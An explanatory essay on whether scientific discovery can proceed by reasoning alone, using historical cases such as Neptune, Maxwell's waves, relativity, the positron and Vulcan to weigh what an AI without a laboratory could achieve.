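# Discovery by reasoning and discovery by experiment: what the history of science suggests about AI without a laboratory

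## What counts as discovery by reasoning alone?

Almost every scientific discovery has required both reasoning about known facts and gathering new ones, but in very different proportions. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each worked out on paper that an unseen planet was probably pulling Uranus off course, and astronomers soon found the planet, Neptune. A few decades later Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch needed microscopes and culture dishes to establish that microbes cause disease. Philosophers have long argued about how much reasoning can discover without new evidence. Most today are empiricists, who hold that all knowledge of the world comes in the end from experience.

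The question now arises for artificial intelligence because a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text) can take in a whole scientific literature but cannot physically carry out experiments. Some writers expect a sufficiently intelligent system to need very few experiments, a view best known from Eliezer Yudkowsky's disputed remark about what a superintelligence could infer from video of a falling apple. Others expect experiments to limit the speed of discovery however clever the system is, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence can remove this limit "thinkism".

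### Observation, experiment, theory and simulation

Observing means recording what happens without intervening, while experimenting means deliberately changing part of the world to see what follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives looking at a berry on a vine and noting its colour as an example of observation, and pressing out the juice and adding reagents to test for copper as an example of an experiment.

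In *Are computer simulations experiments?*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart (2017) requires an experimenter to intervene on a system, observe that same system, and do both in order to learn how it reacts. An astronomer using a telescope isn't experimenting, because she moves the telescope but observes the star. A potter shapes clay and watches it closely, but he isn't experimenting either, because his only aim is to make a pot.

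Intervening matters mostly because it helps identify causes. If two things go together in the data, one may cause the other, or something else may cause both, and changing one of them is the direct way to find out. For this reason *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper on automated research, treats purely observational data as evidence of correlation and never of cause. That is too strict. The philosophers Boyd and Matthiessen, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argue that some observations are just as useful as experiments for learning about causes, provided the observer can model the other influences and allow for them. Astronomy relies on such observations, and people know enough about the solar system to make these allowances. The condition is much harder to meet for the inside of a living cell, because people know much less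 about it.

A theory is a general account from which one can derive what should happen in particular cases. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory is a set of sentences or a family of mathematical models, but nothing below depends on the answer. Simulation means computing how a system would behave, either from known laws or from a model fitted to data. Beisbart's example is a cosmologist who starts with an almost even spread of matter in the early universe and simulates how it evolves until galaxies form. The output doesn't match the real sky, so she changes the starting conditions and runs the simulation again.

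A scientist running a simulation tinkers with it and can be surprised by the results, which is why some philosophers class simulations as experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) recounts the debate, which has gone on for about a quarter of a century. Beisbart thinks simulations are not experiments, because the scientist doesn't intervene on the system being simulated and isn't trying to learn about the computer. At most, he thinks, a simulation models an experiment that someone might do. His distinction seems the right one for judging what a reasoner can do without a laboratory. A simulation works out the consequences of the laws, numbers and approximations that people put into it. Those consequences may be new to everyone, but if the inputs are wrong, more computing won't supply the missing fact.

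### Deduction, induction and abduction

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who earned his living as a working physical scientist, sorted inferences into three kinds in the 1860s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* explains them with balls drawn from an urn, but a messy kitchen will do as well. Suppose Ana shares a house with Ben, and take three statements:

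- Rule: whenever Ben has a midnight snack, he leaves crumbs on the table.
- Case: Ben had a midnight snack last night.
- Result: there are crumbs on the table this morning.

Deduction, induction and abduction each start from two facts and infer a third. Suppose the three facts are that Ana's housemate Ben always leaves crumbs when he snacks at night, that he had a snack last night, and that there are crumbs on the table. In deduction, Ana knows Ben's habit and heard him eating at one o'clock, so she concludes before getting out of bed that there will be crumbs. If her premises are true, her conclusion must be too. In induction, she has found crumbs after each of twenty midnight snacks and concludes that Ben always leaves them. This goes beyond her evidence because he might wipe the table tomorrow. In abduction, she knows his habit and heard nothing, but she finds crumbs and concludes that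 he had a snack. This goes beyond her evidence because the crumbs could have another cause. A burglar might have eaten there, or a third housemate might have scattered them to get Ben into trouble. Ana prefers the snack because it is a simpler explanation.

New ideas come from abduction, which is harder in science than in Ana's kitchen. Adams and Leverrier already had a rule, Newton's law of gravitation, but they had to think of a case, which was a planet no one had seen. Sometimes the reasoner has no rule either and has to invent a law as well.

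Philosophers use the word "abduction" in two senses. Peirce meant proposing an explanation in order to test it. Most philosophers now mean the later step of judging which available explanation is best and believing it. Igor Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, points out that Peirce's writings on abduction never mention a best explanation. Peirce's sense is the one that matters for discovery, since somebody has to think of an explanation before anybody can rank it. If the true explanation never occurred to anyone, the later step may select only "the best of a bad lot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) credits this well-known objection to Bas van Fraassen. A more intelligent reasoner should do better here because it will think of more explanations, but more of them may also fit the facts equally well.

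Peirce eventually turned the three inferences into a procedure. A scientist guesses at an explanation for something surprising (abduction), works out what else must be true if the guess is right (deduction), and checks whether it is (which Peirce came to call induction). If the check fails, the scientist guesses again. Ana could run a small experiment by changing the lock on the back door and seeing whether the crumbs stop. Guessing and deriving take only thought, but checking requires facts that did not go into the guess, and a reasoner without a laboratory depends on somebody having already written them down.

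### Four levels of access

How much a reasoner can discover depends on what it has to work with. It helps to separate four situations:

1. **No data.** The reasoner has no facts about the world, only thought.
2. **The existing record.** The reasoner has all the data, papers and know-how that people had written down when it started work.
3. **The record plus computing power.** The reasoner can also run simulations and very large calculations.
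4. **The record plus delegated experiments.** The reasoner designs experiments, and people or robots carry them out and report back.

Outside mathematics, almost no discoveries belong at the no-data level. The best candidate is Galileo's argument about falling bodies, which the philosopher James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, defends as knowledge of nature by thought alone. Aristotle held that heavy things fall faster than light ones. If a musket ball is tied to a cannon ball, the pair weighs more than the cannon ball alone, so it should fall faster. But the musket ball is slower and should hold the cannon ball back, so the pair should also fall slower. Aristotle's theory therefore contradicts itself, and the way to avoid the contradiction is to accept that everything falls at the same speed.

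Brown concedes that Galileo's argument uses empirical knowledge, and claims only that no *new* data came in between Aristotle's theory and Galileo's. So even if Brown is right about everything else, the argument is reasoning from the existing record. Brown also mentions that real cannon balls land before musket balls because of the air. The argument leaves out air, so someone had to learn from experience where its conclusion holds.

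John Norton takes the opposite view in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*. He argues that pure thought can only transform what people already know, so every thought experiment is an ordinary argument, vividly presented, whose premises come from experience. The most persuasive evidence is a set of thought experiments that contradict one another. In one, a helicopter rotor repeatedly doubles in radius and halves in speed. On simple assumptions about the airflow, the lift stays the same at every step, so the limit is an infinitely large rotor that stands still and yet produces lift. In another, a rotor that isn't turning, and so produces no lift, repeatedly doubles in size. The limit is again an infinite rotor at rest, but this time with no lift. Both arguments sound plausible, but at least one contains a mistake, and their vividness doesn't help identify which.

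Einstein is the usual example of a physicist who made discoveries by reasoning, but he had data too. At sixteen he imagined chasing a beam of light and seeing a frozen wave. In the recollection that Brown quotes, Einstein rejected this picture "on the basis of experience" as well as on the basis of Maxwell's equations, which condensed decades of electrical measurements. For general relativity, his theory of gravity, the key fact was that an object's resistance to being pushed exactly matches the strength with which gravity pulls it. Tom Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein had too little data for induction to explain the theory. That may be so, but the little data he had was strong evidence. The same paper reports that Newton had checked this equality to one part in a thousand with pendulums, and that Loránd Eötvös later checked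 it to one part in a billion.

What a reasoner can discover from the existing record depends on what the record contains, and it has gaps. In London's cholera outbreak of 1849, the physician William Farr found that death rates fell steadily with height above the Thames. He thought bad air was collecting in low places. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Alvin Djajadikerta uses the case to argue that an AI system trained on Farr's tables could have predicted which districts would suffer next, but could never have arrived at a waterborne microbe, because no one had recorded such a thing. This argument doesn't separate proposing an explanation from establishing that it is right. As Djajadikerta also notes, the pattern fitted dirty river water just as well as bad air, so a good reasoner could have proposed water as the cause. But Farr's death rates by height could not have shown which explanation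 was right. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several theories fit all the available data.

Other gaps come from how scientists write up their work. *Scaling Science* (2026) points to selective reporting, which gives later readers, human or machine, a poor idea of the conditions under which experiments fail. Also missing is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that its holders have not written down and perhaps cannot. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, Nathan DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory gives the examples of knowing whether an instrument is behaving normally or whether a specimen is typical.

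Computing power lets researchers learn more from the existing record. A good simulation can rule out most of the candidates before anyone runs an experiment. But people find out whether a simulation is good by comparing it with measurements, so this level depends on old experiments even where it needs no new ones. DeBardeleben identifies the limit, which is that a model cannot use a measurement no one has made.

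A reasoner that delegates experiments effectively has a laboratory, though a slow one that it can't operate itself. Much current work with AI is of this type. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses the word "co-scientist" for a system that does some of the research while people keep at least one task, such as running the physical experiments. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), every existing system can perform only certain classes of experiment, and systems that write their own procedures mostly recombine steps from their documentation or training data. A good deal of experimental science has consisted of inventing new kinds of measurement, which is different from recombining known steps.

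### Proposing, establishing and making

Philosophers have disagreed about what "discovery" includes. In 1840 William Whewell, one of the first philosophers to write about it at length, said it had three parts, which were a "happy thought", the development of that thought to tie the known facts together, and the verification of the result. Most later philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, excluded verification and used the word for having the idea, with or without developing it.

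A slightly different division is more useful for asking what reasoning can achieve. It separates proposing an idea, establishing that it is true, and making something that works. Popular accounts tend to treat these as one step. Reasoning about known results led James Clerk Maxwell to equations implying that electromagnetic waves could travel through space at frequencies nobody had detected. That was the proposal. Heinrich Hertz established that it was true in the 1880s by producing and detecting the waves in a laboratory. Radio came later, after a lot of engineering. The stages do not always come in this order. Farmers, for example, bred better cattle for centuries before anyone had the idea of a gene.

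Neptune was a theory-led discovery, meaning that the decisive step was reasoning from the existing record and the test came afterwards. Who gets the credit depends on whether discovery means proposing the planet, as Adams and Leverrier did, or establishing that it exists, as the astronomers who saw it through a telescope did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the story to show the power of abduction, but reserves the word "discovered" for the sighting.

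The same ambiguity affects how people count AI's achievements. In 2023 Google DeepMind used a system called GNoME to predict which crystal structures would be stable, and Djajadikerta describes the outcome as the discovery of 2.2 million new materials. These are proposals, and to establish that any one of the materials exists, someone has to make it or find it. Finding out whether it is useful is a further step that usually takes longer.

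## Which great advances in physics came mostly from theory?

Most of the famous theory-led discoveries are in physics. The best-known examples are Neptune, electromagnetic waves, general relativity and the positron, the electron's antimatter counterpart. In all four, theorists made considerable progress using data that other people had already collected. But those data were unusually good, and confirmation took anywhere from three weeks to more than twenty years.

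### Neptune

Astronomers had been recording the position of Uranus since 1690, at first mistaking it for a star. By the 1840s it was drifting off the path they had calculated from Newton's law of gravitation. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, puts the error at 50 to 100 arcseconds. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, and the full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds wide. Astronomers could notice so small an error only because both their observations and their calculations were excellent.

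Leverrier (often written Le Verrier) took up the problem in the summer of 1845. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) reports that he worked without assistants and left about 1,300 handwritten pages. He first recalculated how Jupiter and Saturn pull on Uranus and reworked the old observations, which reduced the error but didn't remove it. He then ruled out a thin medium slowing Uranus down, a large undiscovered moon and a comet because none of them fit the data. He refused to change the law of gravitation until everything else had failed, so the remaining explanation was an unseen planet.

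To find Neptune, Leverrier had to reverse the usual calculation and infer the planet from its effect on Uranus's orbit. A heavy planet far away pulls on Uranus much as a lighter one nearby does, so he couldn't easily determine both mass and distance from the data. He started with a guess for the distance, about 38 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, based on the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets with no theory behind it.

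Urbain Le Verrier presented a full orbit for the planet now called Neptune to the Academy of Sciences in Paris on 31 August 1846. He later wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, asking him to look for it. The letter arrived on 23 September. That night Galle read out the positions of stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart, until they came to one that wasn't on the chart. It was the planet, 52 arcminutes from the predicted place, or a little under twice the Moon's apparent width.

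The orbit, however, was badly wrong. Leverrier had put the planet's average distance from the Sun at 36 times the Earth's and said that it could not be less than 35, but the true figure is 30. He calculated about twice the planet's true mass and a year of 217 Earth years instead of 165. The American astronomer Benjamin Peirce therefore called the discovery "a happy accident". Krajnović disagrees, and he seems to be right. Leverrier's elongated orbit ran close to Neptune's real path in the years that mattered, as it had to in order to fit the disturbances in Uranus's motion. He got the planet's direction right because the observations determined it, but he had guessed the distance.

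Neptune had also been recorded before its discovery. J. J. Lalande's French star survey logged it as a star on two nights in May 1795, with a note that the sighting was doubtful because the star seemed to have moved. Sears Cook Walker of the US Naval Observatory found the entry after the discovery by tracing the new planet's orbit backwards. A good enough reasoner could in principle have found strong support for the prediction in old catalogues, without any new observations, but Leverrier's wrong orbit would have made it hard to know which entry to look at.

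### Electromagnetic waves

By the 1850s experimenters had established how charges attract and repel, how currents produce magnetism and how changing magnetism produces currents. Michael Faraday, who discovered the last of these effects, had suggested in 1846 that light might be a disturbance running along lines of force. Longair (2015), in *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’*, quotes Maxwell as saying that Faraday's theory of light was the same in substance as his own, except that in 1846 nobody had the data to calculate the speed of the disturbance.

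Physicists in the 1850s had two units of electric charge, one based on the force between charges at rest and the other on the magnetic force that currents exert. In 1856, Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch published the number of units of the first kind in one unit of the second. This ratio is a speed, because a current is charge in motion.

*On the First Electromagnetic Measurement of the Velocity of Light* (Assis, 2003) reprints Weber and Kohlrausch's paper in translation. They charged a Leyden jar, a glass jar that stores electricity, and worked out how much charge it held from the force between charged balls. Then they discharged the jar through a coil of 5,635 turns and measured how far a magnetic needle swung. Five runs gave an average of 155,370,000 metres per second. The two men pictured a current as positive and negative charge flowing in opposite directions, and counted only the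 positive half. Counting both halves, as Maxwell did, doubles the figure to 310,740,000 metres per second.

Maxwell's contribution began with a mechanical model. In 1861 he imagined space as full of spinning vortices, with small electric particles between them acting like ball bearings. The particles could flow in a wire, but in an insulator or in empty space they could only shift a little and spring back. Maxwell reasoned that even this small shift was a brief current, and so should produce magnetism. Nobody had measured this effect. If it was real, a changing electric field would create a magnetic field, just as Faraday had shown that a changing magnetic field creates an electric one. Each field could then keep the other going, and the disturbance would travel.

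The speed of the wave in empty space follows from the equations:

speed = 1 / √(ε₀μ₀)

Here the constants ε₀ and μ₀ set the strength of electric and magnetic forces respectively. This combination is the ratio that Weber and Kohlrausch had measured, so the predicted speed was 310,740,000 metres per second, with no adjustable constants. In his 1865 paper, *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field*, Maxwell compared this prediction with three values for the speed of light. The last two columns below compare each value with his prediction and with the modern value, 299,792,458 metres per second.

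| Source of the figure | Metres per second | Compared with Maxwell's prediction | Compared with the modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Kohlrausch, from electricity and magnetism | 310,740,000 | – | 3.7% too high |
| Hippolyte Fizeau, light in air | 314,858,000 | 1.3% higher | 5.0% too high |
| Léon Foucault, light in air | 298,000,000 | 4.1% lower | 0.6% too low |
| Astronomers, from the yearly apparent shift of the stars | 308,000,000 | 0.9% lower | 2.7% too high |

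Maxwell pointed out that the electrical experimenters had used light only to see their instruments, and that Foucault had used no electricity or magnetism. He concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. The close match with Fizeau's speed of light was partly luck, since both numbers were too high and Weber and Kohlrausch's five runs varied by almost 8%. But the electrical figure could have been any speed, so agreement within a few per cent was strong evidence.

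Weber had the same number several years before Maxwell used it. Merz (1906), a historian of nineteenth-century thought, wrote that Weber seems to have seen no physical meaning in its closeness to the speed of light. The match was also harder to see in Weber's notation, where the constant was larger by a factor of √2, at about 439,000 kilometres per second. In 1857 Gustav Kirchhoff calculated that electrical signals should travel along a wire of negligible resistance at the speed of light. Maxwell added a reason for such waves to cross empty space.

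Maxwell dropped the vortices in his 1865 paper and kept the equations. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a theorist reaching the right equations with the help of a false picture.

In 1887 and 1888, Hertz confirmed the theory at frequencies far below those of light. He made sparks jump across a gap, which set charge surging back and forth tens of millions of times a second, and saw tiny sparks in a loop of wire elsewhere in the room. He reflected the waves off a metal sheet to measure their wavelength, and from that he calculated a speed roughly equal to that of light. This was more than twenty years after Maxwell published his paper and nine years after Maxwell died. Physicists who knew the equations had still needed to work out how to build a transmitter and a detector.

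### Special relativity

Maxwell's equations give a definite speed for light, which raises the question of what that speed is relative to. Physicists assumed that it was relative to the ether, a medium thought to fill space and carry light as air carries sound. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so careful measurements should have revealed its motion through the ether, but they did not.

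In 1905 Einstein abandoned the ether. He assumed that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a steady velocity, and that everyone measures the same speed for light. Both can be true only if observers in relative motion disagree about distances and times, and Einstein worked out by how much.

Historians have mostly abandoned the view that special relativity was a response to one experiment, which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley carried out in 1887. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and looked for a difference in travel time due to the Earth's motion. Gerald Holton argued in 1969 that the experiment had at most a small and indirect influence on Einstein. Textbooks often present the theory as a response to the experiment, and Zahavy repeats that account.

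Einstein's own later accounts vary, and they need particular care because, according to *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (Giacomini, 2026), he had a habit of presenting theoretical physics as solitary work that owed little to reading. In Giacomini's example, which is from another field, Einstein said he hadn't known of a book by the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs when he submitted a paper with very similar ideas in June 1902. Library registers show that a copy had reached Basel that April. Historians can therefore no longer assume that he couldn't have obtained the book, though this doesn't prove that he read it.

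Documents from the time are better evidence. The 1905 paper opens with a magnet and a coil of wire. Moving either one produces the same current, yet the standard theory explained the two cases differently, and Einstein thought this couldn't be right. He mentions the failed attempts to detect motion through the ether only in passing, without naming any. In December 1901 he had written to Mileva Marić, his future wife, that he wanted to study what Hendrik Lorentz and Paul Drude had written on the electrodynamics of moving bodies. Lorentz had spent years making Maxwell's theory fit the results of experiments that looked for motion through the ether.

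Experiment guided Einstein, but mostly indirectly. The chronology of relevant results in *On the origin of Special Relativity* includes James Bradley's discovery in 1728 that the stars appear to shift slightly over the year, and Fizeau's measurement in 1851 of the speed of light in flowing water. By 1905 theorists had built much of this evidence into equations, so Einstein could reason from the equations without going back to each experiment.

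Lorentz had arrived at the same formulas for moving bodies as Einstein while keeping the ether. Their theories made the same predictions, so no one could have chosen between them from the data alone, a clear case of underdetermination. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's version because it needed fewer assumptions and fitted better with the rest of physics.

Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026), in *The Coherence Principle*, try to turn this kind of preference into a calculation. They list the well-tested rules of existing physics and reduce a theory's starting probability for each rule it breaks without independent motivation. In the simplest version, each such violation multiplies the probability by about 0.37. They say that the method, applied to the past, favours both of Einstein's theories of relativity when one defines the rules for the right domain and at the right time, but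 meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. A physicist in 1900 had to decide whether to trust Maxwell's equations or Newton's mechanics where the two conflicted, and Newton's mechanics had been successful for two centuries.

### General relativity

Special relativity left out gravity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, but special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light, so one of the two theories had to change.

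Einstein had two important facts to work with. Everything falls at the same rate, as Eötvös's precise tests had confirmed, and Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than expected, as Leverrier found in 1859. The point in Mercury's elliptical orbit closest to the Sun slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement but leaves about 43 arcseconds a century unexplained (Leverrier's own figure was about 40), which would add up to one extra turn in about three million years.

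The decisive idea came in 1907. *Bending space–time* (Longair, 2015) quotes a 1922 lecture in which Einstein recalled being startled by the thought that a person in free fall "will not feel his own weight". Suppose that someone wakes up in a closed lift and sees objects drop to the floor. The lift may be standing on the Earth, or it may be accelerating upwards far out in space, with the floor rising to meet the objects. Because everything falls at the same rate on the Earth, the person can't tell which by watching things fall. Einstein assumed that no other experiment inside the lift could distinguish the two cases either. This is the equivalence principle, and it holds in regions small enough for gravity to be nearly uniform.

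The equivalence of gravity and acceleration has consequences that nobody had observed. When a beam of light crosses a lift that is accelerating upward, the lift speeds up while the light is on its way, so the beam strikes the far wall slightly lower than it would if the lift's speed were constant. To someone inside, the beam's path looks curved. If gravity and acceleration are equivalent, gravity must bend light as well. A similar argument shows that clocks run slower close to a heavy body.

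In 1911 Einstein calculated that starlight grazing the Sun should bend by 0.87 arcseconds, half the correct value. Johann von Soldner had obtained the same answer from Newton's physics in 1801. Einstein's calculation included gravity's effect on time, but he didn't yet know that gravity also curves space.

To extend relativity to gravity, Einstein needed the geometry of curved spaces, which mathematicians had developed decades earlier with no such use in mind. His mathematician friend Marcel Grossmann found it for him. The two published a first version of the theory in 1913, but it was wrong. Einstein reached the final equations in November 1915, eight years after the original idea.

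The same month he used them to calculate Mercury's orbit. The extra turn in each orbit, measured in radians, is

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is Mercury's average distance from the Sun and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For the Sun, GM/c² is about 1.48 kilometres. Mercury's average distance is 57.9 million kilometres and e is 0.206. The formula gives 0.104 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Astronomers had already measured every quantity in the formula for other reasons, so Einstein couldn't have adjusted anything to get the answer he wanted.

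The final theory also doubled the predicted bending of starlight to 1.75 arcseconds. This was a real prediction, because no one had yet measured the bending. Stars that appear close to the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse, so astronomers had to photograph them then and again when the Sun was elsewhere, and compare their positions. British teams did this for the eclipse of 29 May 1919, from Príncipe, off West Africa, and from Sobral in Brazil.

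At Príncipe, clouds spoiled most of the photographs, and the few usable stars gave a deflection of 1.61 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of 0.31. At Sobral, a small back-up telescope gave 1.98, with an uncertainty of 0.12. The main telescope there had gone out of focus, and its blurred plates gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, or 1.52 assuming the Sun's heat hadn't changed the scale of the images. The astronomers set these plates aside, and some later critics accused Arthur Eddington, who led the Príncipe team, of discarding data to help Einstein. *Gravitational lensing*, a later review, reports a re-analysis that clears him. Still, confirming the theory depended on practical judgements about a telescope, which reasoning about gravity could not have supplied.

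Other tests took much longer. Einstein predicted in 1907 that gravity slows clocks, and physicists first confirmed this convincingly in a laboratory in 1960. He predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but physicists did not detect them until 2015.

Experiment guided Einstein here, though less closely than in most of physics. Without evidence that all objects fall at the same rate, he would have had no reason to believe the equivalence principle. In a surviving manuscript, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso applied the 1913 theory to Mercury and got only 18 arcseconds a century. Einstein didn't give up the theory at once, but in a letter of November 1915 he listed this failure among his reasons for abandoning it. His years of reasoning produced at least two wrong answers before the right one, and an old astronomical measurement helped him recognise one of them.

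### The positron and the Higgs boson

In the late 1920s physicists had two successful theories that did not fit together: quantum mechanics, which described electrons in atoms, and special relativity, which described fast-moving objects. Precise measurements of the light that hydrogen gives off had also shown that electrons behave like tiny spinning magnets. Theorists had added this spin to their equations to match the measurements rather than deriving it from theory.

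In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that obeyed both theories. Its spin followed from the equation without any extra assumption, and so did the strength of its magnetism, very nearly. But there was a difficulty. In relativity, a particle's energy E depends on its momentum p and its mass m:

E² = (pc)² + (mc²)²

Like any equation for a square, this one has a positive and a negative solution. Physicists had always discarded the negative one. Dirac couldn't, because in quantum mechanics an ordinary electron could drop into a negative-energy state, though nobody had seen one do so.

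Dirac suggested that electrons already fill all the negative-energy states, leaving no room for more. A gap among them would then look like a particle with positive charge. At first he thought these gaps were protons, the only positive particles then known, even though a proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron. Robert Oppenheimer objected that ordinary atoms would then destroy themselves almost at once, and Hermann Weyl showed that the gap must have the same mass as the electron. In 1931 Dirac accepted this and proposed a new particle, the anti-electron. He had been slow to believe his own equation because nothing yet observed matched it.

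Carl Anderson found the particle in California in 1932 while studying cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach the Earth from space. He used a cloud chamber, in which charged particles leave visible trails. A magnetic field around the chamber bent positive and negative particles in opposite directions. One trail passed through a lead plate and curved more sharply on one side of it. The particle must have slowed down in the lead, so it was moving toward the side with the sharper curve, and the direction of the bend showed that it was positive. The trail was also much too long for a proton with that curvature. Anderson was not looking for Dirac's particle, and it was Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini who made the connection with Dirac's theory in 1933, after taking many more photographs. The discovery came four years after Dirac's equation and about one year after his explicit prediction.

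The Higgs boson took far longer to find. In the early 1960s theorists wanted to describe the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, with the kind of mathematics that works for electromagnetism. This mathematics seemed to require that the particles carrying the force have no mass, but the weak force acts only over very short distances, which implies that they are heavy. In 1964 several theorists, among them Peter Higgs, François Englert and Robert Brout, showed that a field filling all of space could give these particles mass while keeping the same kind of mathematics. Higgs pointed out that such a field should have a particle of its own.

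The theory that predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 didn't fix its mass, so experimenters had to search a wide range. They announced its discovery 48 years later, in July 2012. They needed the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, a ring 27 kilometres around, because only about one proton collision in several billion produces a Higgs boson. A faster thinker could have made the prediction a few years earlier at most, and would still have had to wait for the collider.

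### What these discoveries have in common

All these theorists had precise measurements from others to work with. Uranus strayed from its predicted position by only a twentieth of the Moon's width, but that was enough to reveal Neptune, and the mismatch in Mercury's orbit was far smaller. Shalyt and colleagues observe that the deepest advances in physics have often begun when data were sparse or misunderstood. That fits these cases if "sparse" means that there were few data, not that the data were imprecise.

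The problems also involved few variables. For most purposes an astronomer can treat a planet as a point with a mass, a position and a velocity, moving through nearly empty space under one force. Krajnović counts seven unknowns in the problem that Leverrier and Adams faced, and even with so few, different combinations of mass and orbit fitted the data almost equally well. Electrons are simpler still because they are all identical, so results from one apply to all of them, which is not true of patients or cells.

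The mathematics was also compact. A few equations covered a huge range of situations, so a theorist could work out the distant consequences of an assumption with pen and paper. This also made contradictions easy to spot. Leverrier knew that Uranus was off course, and Dirac and Einstein each had two good theories that couldn't both be right as they stood. They knew from the conflict where to work, and they could rule out most possible answers because any answer had to keep everything that already worked. Maxwell faced more of a gap than a conflict, since he was trying to bring known effects under one theory.

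These are chosen successes, so they can't show how often such reasoning works. That would take a list of all the comparable predictions theorists have made, including the forgotten ones. On a related question, Jimenez and colleagues roughly estimate that in modern particle physics and cosmology, the theory that broke an established rule turned out to be right in 20 to 40% of settled cases. Trusting the established rules is therefore usually right, but still risky.

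The theorists in these stories did not always succeed. In his 1931 paper on the anti-electron, Dirac also argued that isolated magnetic poles might exist, but nobody has found one. Leverrier explained the motion of Uranus with an unseen planet, then proposed another to explain the motion of Mercury, but that second planet does not exist.

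## How often were good theories wrong, or silent?

### Vulcan

Leverrier's prediction of a second planet was a reasonable guess at the time. To explain the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit, he kept Newton's law and assumed there was unseen matter, as he had done for the drift of Uranus. This time he proposed a planet, or a swarm of small bodies, between Mercury and the Sun.

In December 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had seen a small black dot cross the Sun in March. Leverrier went to question him, came away convinced, and worked out an orbit of just under 20 days. The planet was soon named Vulcan. By Leverrier's own figures it had about a seventeenth of Mercury's mass, far too little to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, so other bodies like it would have to exist. Astronomers looked for about fifty years. Two experienced observers reported Vulcan during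 the total eclipse of 1878, but others watching the same eclipse saw nothing, and photographs of later eclipses showed no such planet.

Other astronomers tried changing Newton's law, in which gravity weakens with the square of the distance. In 1894 Asaph Hall found that an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2 would account for the unexplained part of Mercury's motion. The extra turn in each orbit is π times the change in the exponent, or about 0.10 arcseconds, which adds up to 43 arcseconds a century. Einstein's formula gives the same figure with nothing to adjust, whereas Hall chose his exponent to fit. Measurements of the Moon's orbit later ruled out Hall's exponent. Until then, a planet, a cloud of dust or a new exponent could each be made to match the one unexplained number.

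Physicists have faced this choice between an unseen object and a broken law several times since, and Jimenez and colleagues discuss two examples. In 1930 some radioactive nuclei seemed to be losing energy that nobody could find. Niels Bohr was willing to give up strict conservation of energy, while Wolfgang Pauli proposed an undetected particle, the neutrino. Pauli was right, though physicists did not detect the neutrino directly until 1956. In the second example, from the 1950s, two particles looked identical except in how they decayed. Either they were different particles, or the weak nuclear force violated the mirror symmetry that every other force seemed to obey. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out, from reading the existing record, that nobody had ever tested this symmetry for the weak force, but it took Chien-Shiung Wu's experiment of 1957 to show that the force violates it.

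Keeping the law was therefore right for Uranus and the missing energy, but wrong for Mercury and mirror symmetry. Jimenez and colleagues' scoring method has the same problem. It would have multiplied the starting probability of general relativity by about 0.018 if it had used the rules accepted in 1900.

### Kelvin's age of the Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought he could calculate the Earth's age from the warmth of its rocks. He assumed that the planet had once been molten, had solidified at a uniform temperature, and had been losing heat through its surface ever since. As the cooled outer layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth, so he could use the steepness to estimate how long the planet had been cooling. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007) compares this to finding a roast turkey in the freezer and working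 out from the temperature under its skin how long it has been there.

If heat moves only by conduction, then

age = T² / (πκG²)

where T is the starting temperature, G is the rise in temperature per metre of depth and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took T as 3,900°C from experiments on melting rock, and G as 0.036°C per metre from measurements underground. With κ at about 37 square metres a year, the formula gives 100 million years. Allowing for uncertainty in the measurements, he put the age between 24 million and 400 million years.

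Kelvin's second argument was that the Sun could not shine for more than 100 million years, because the only plausible source he knew for its energy was the gravitational energy released when its matter fell together. The two results seemed to support each other. Geologists wanted far more time, but they had no calculation to set against Kelvin's. One of them, Andrew Ramsay, told him in 1867 that he would accept ten billion years.

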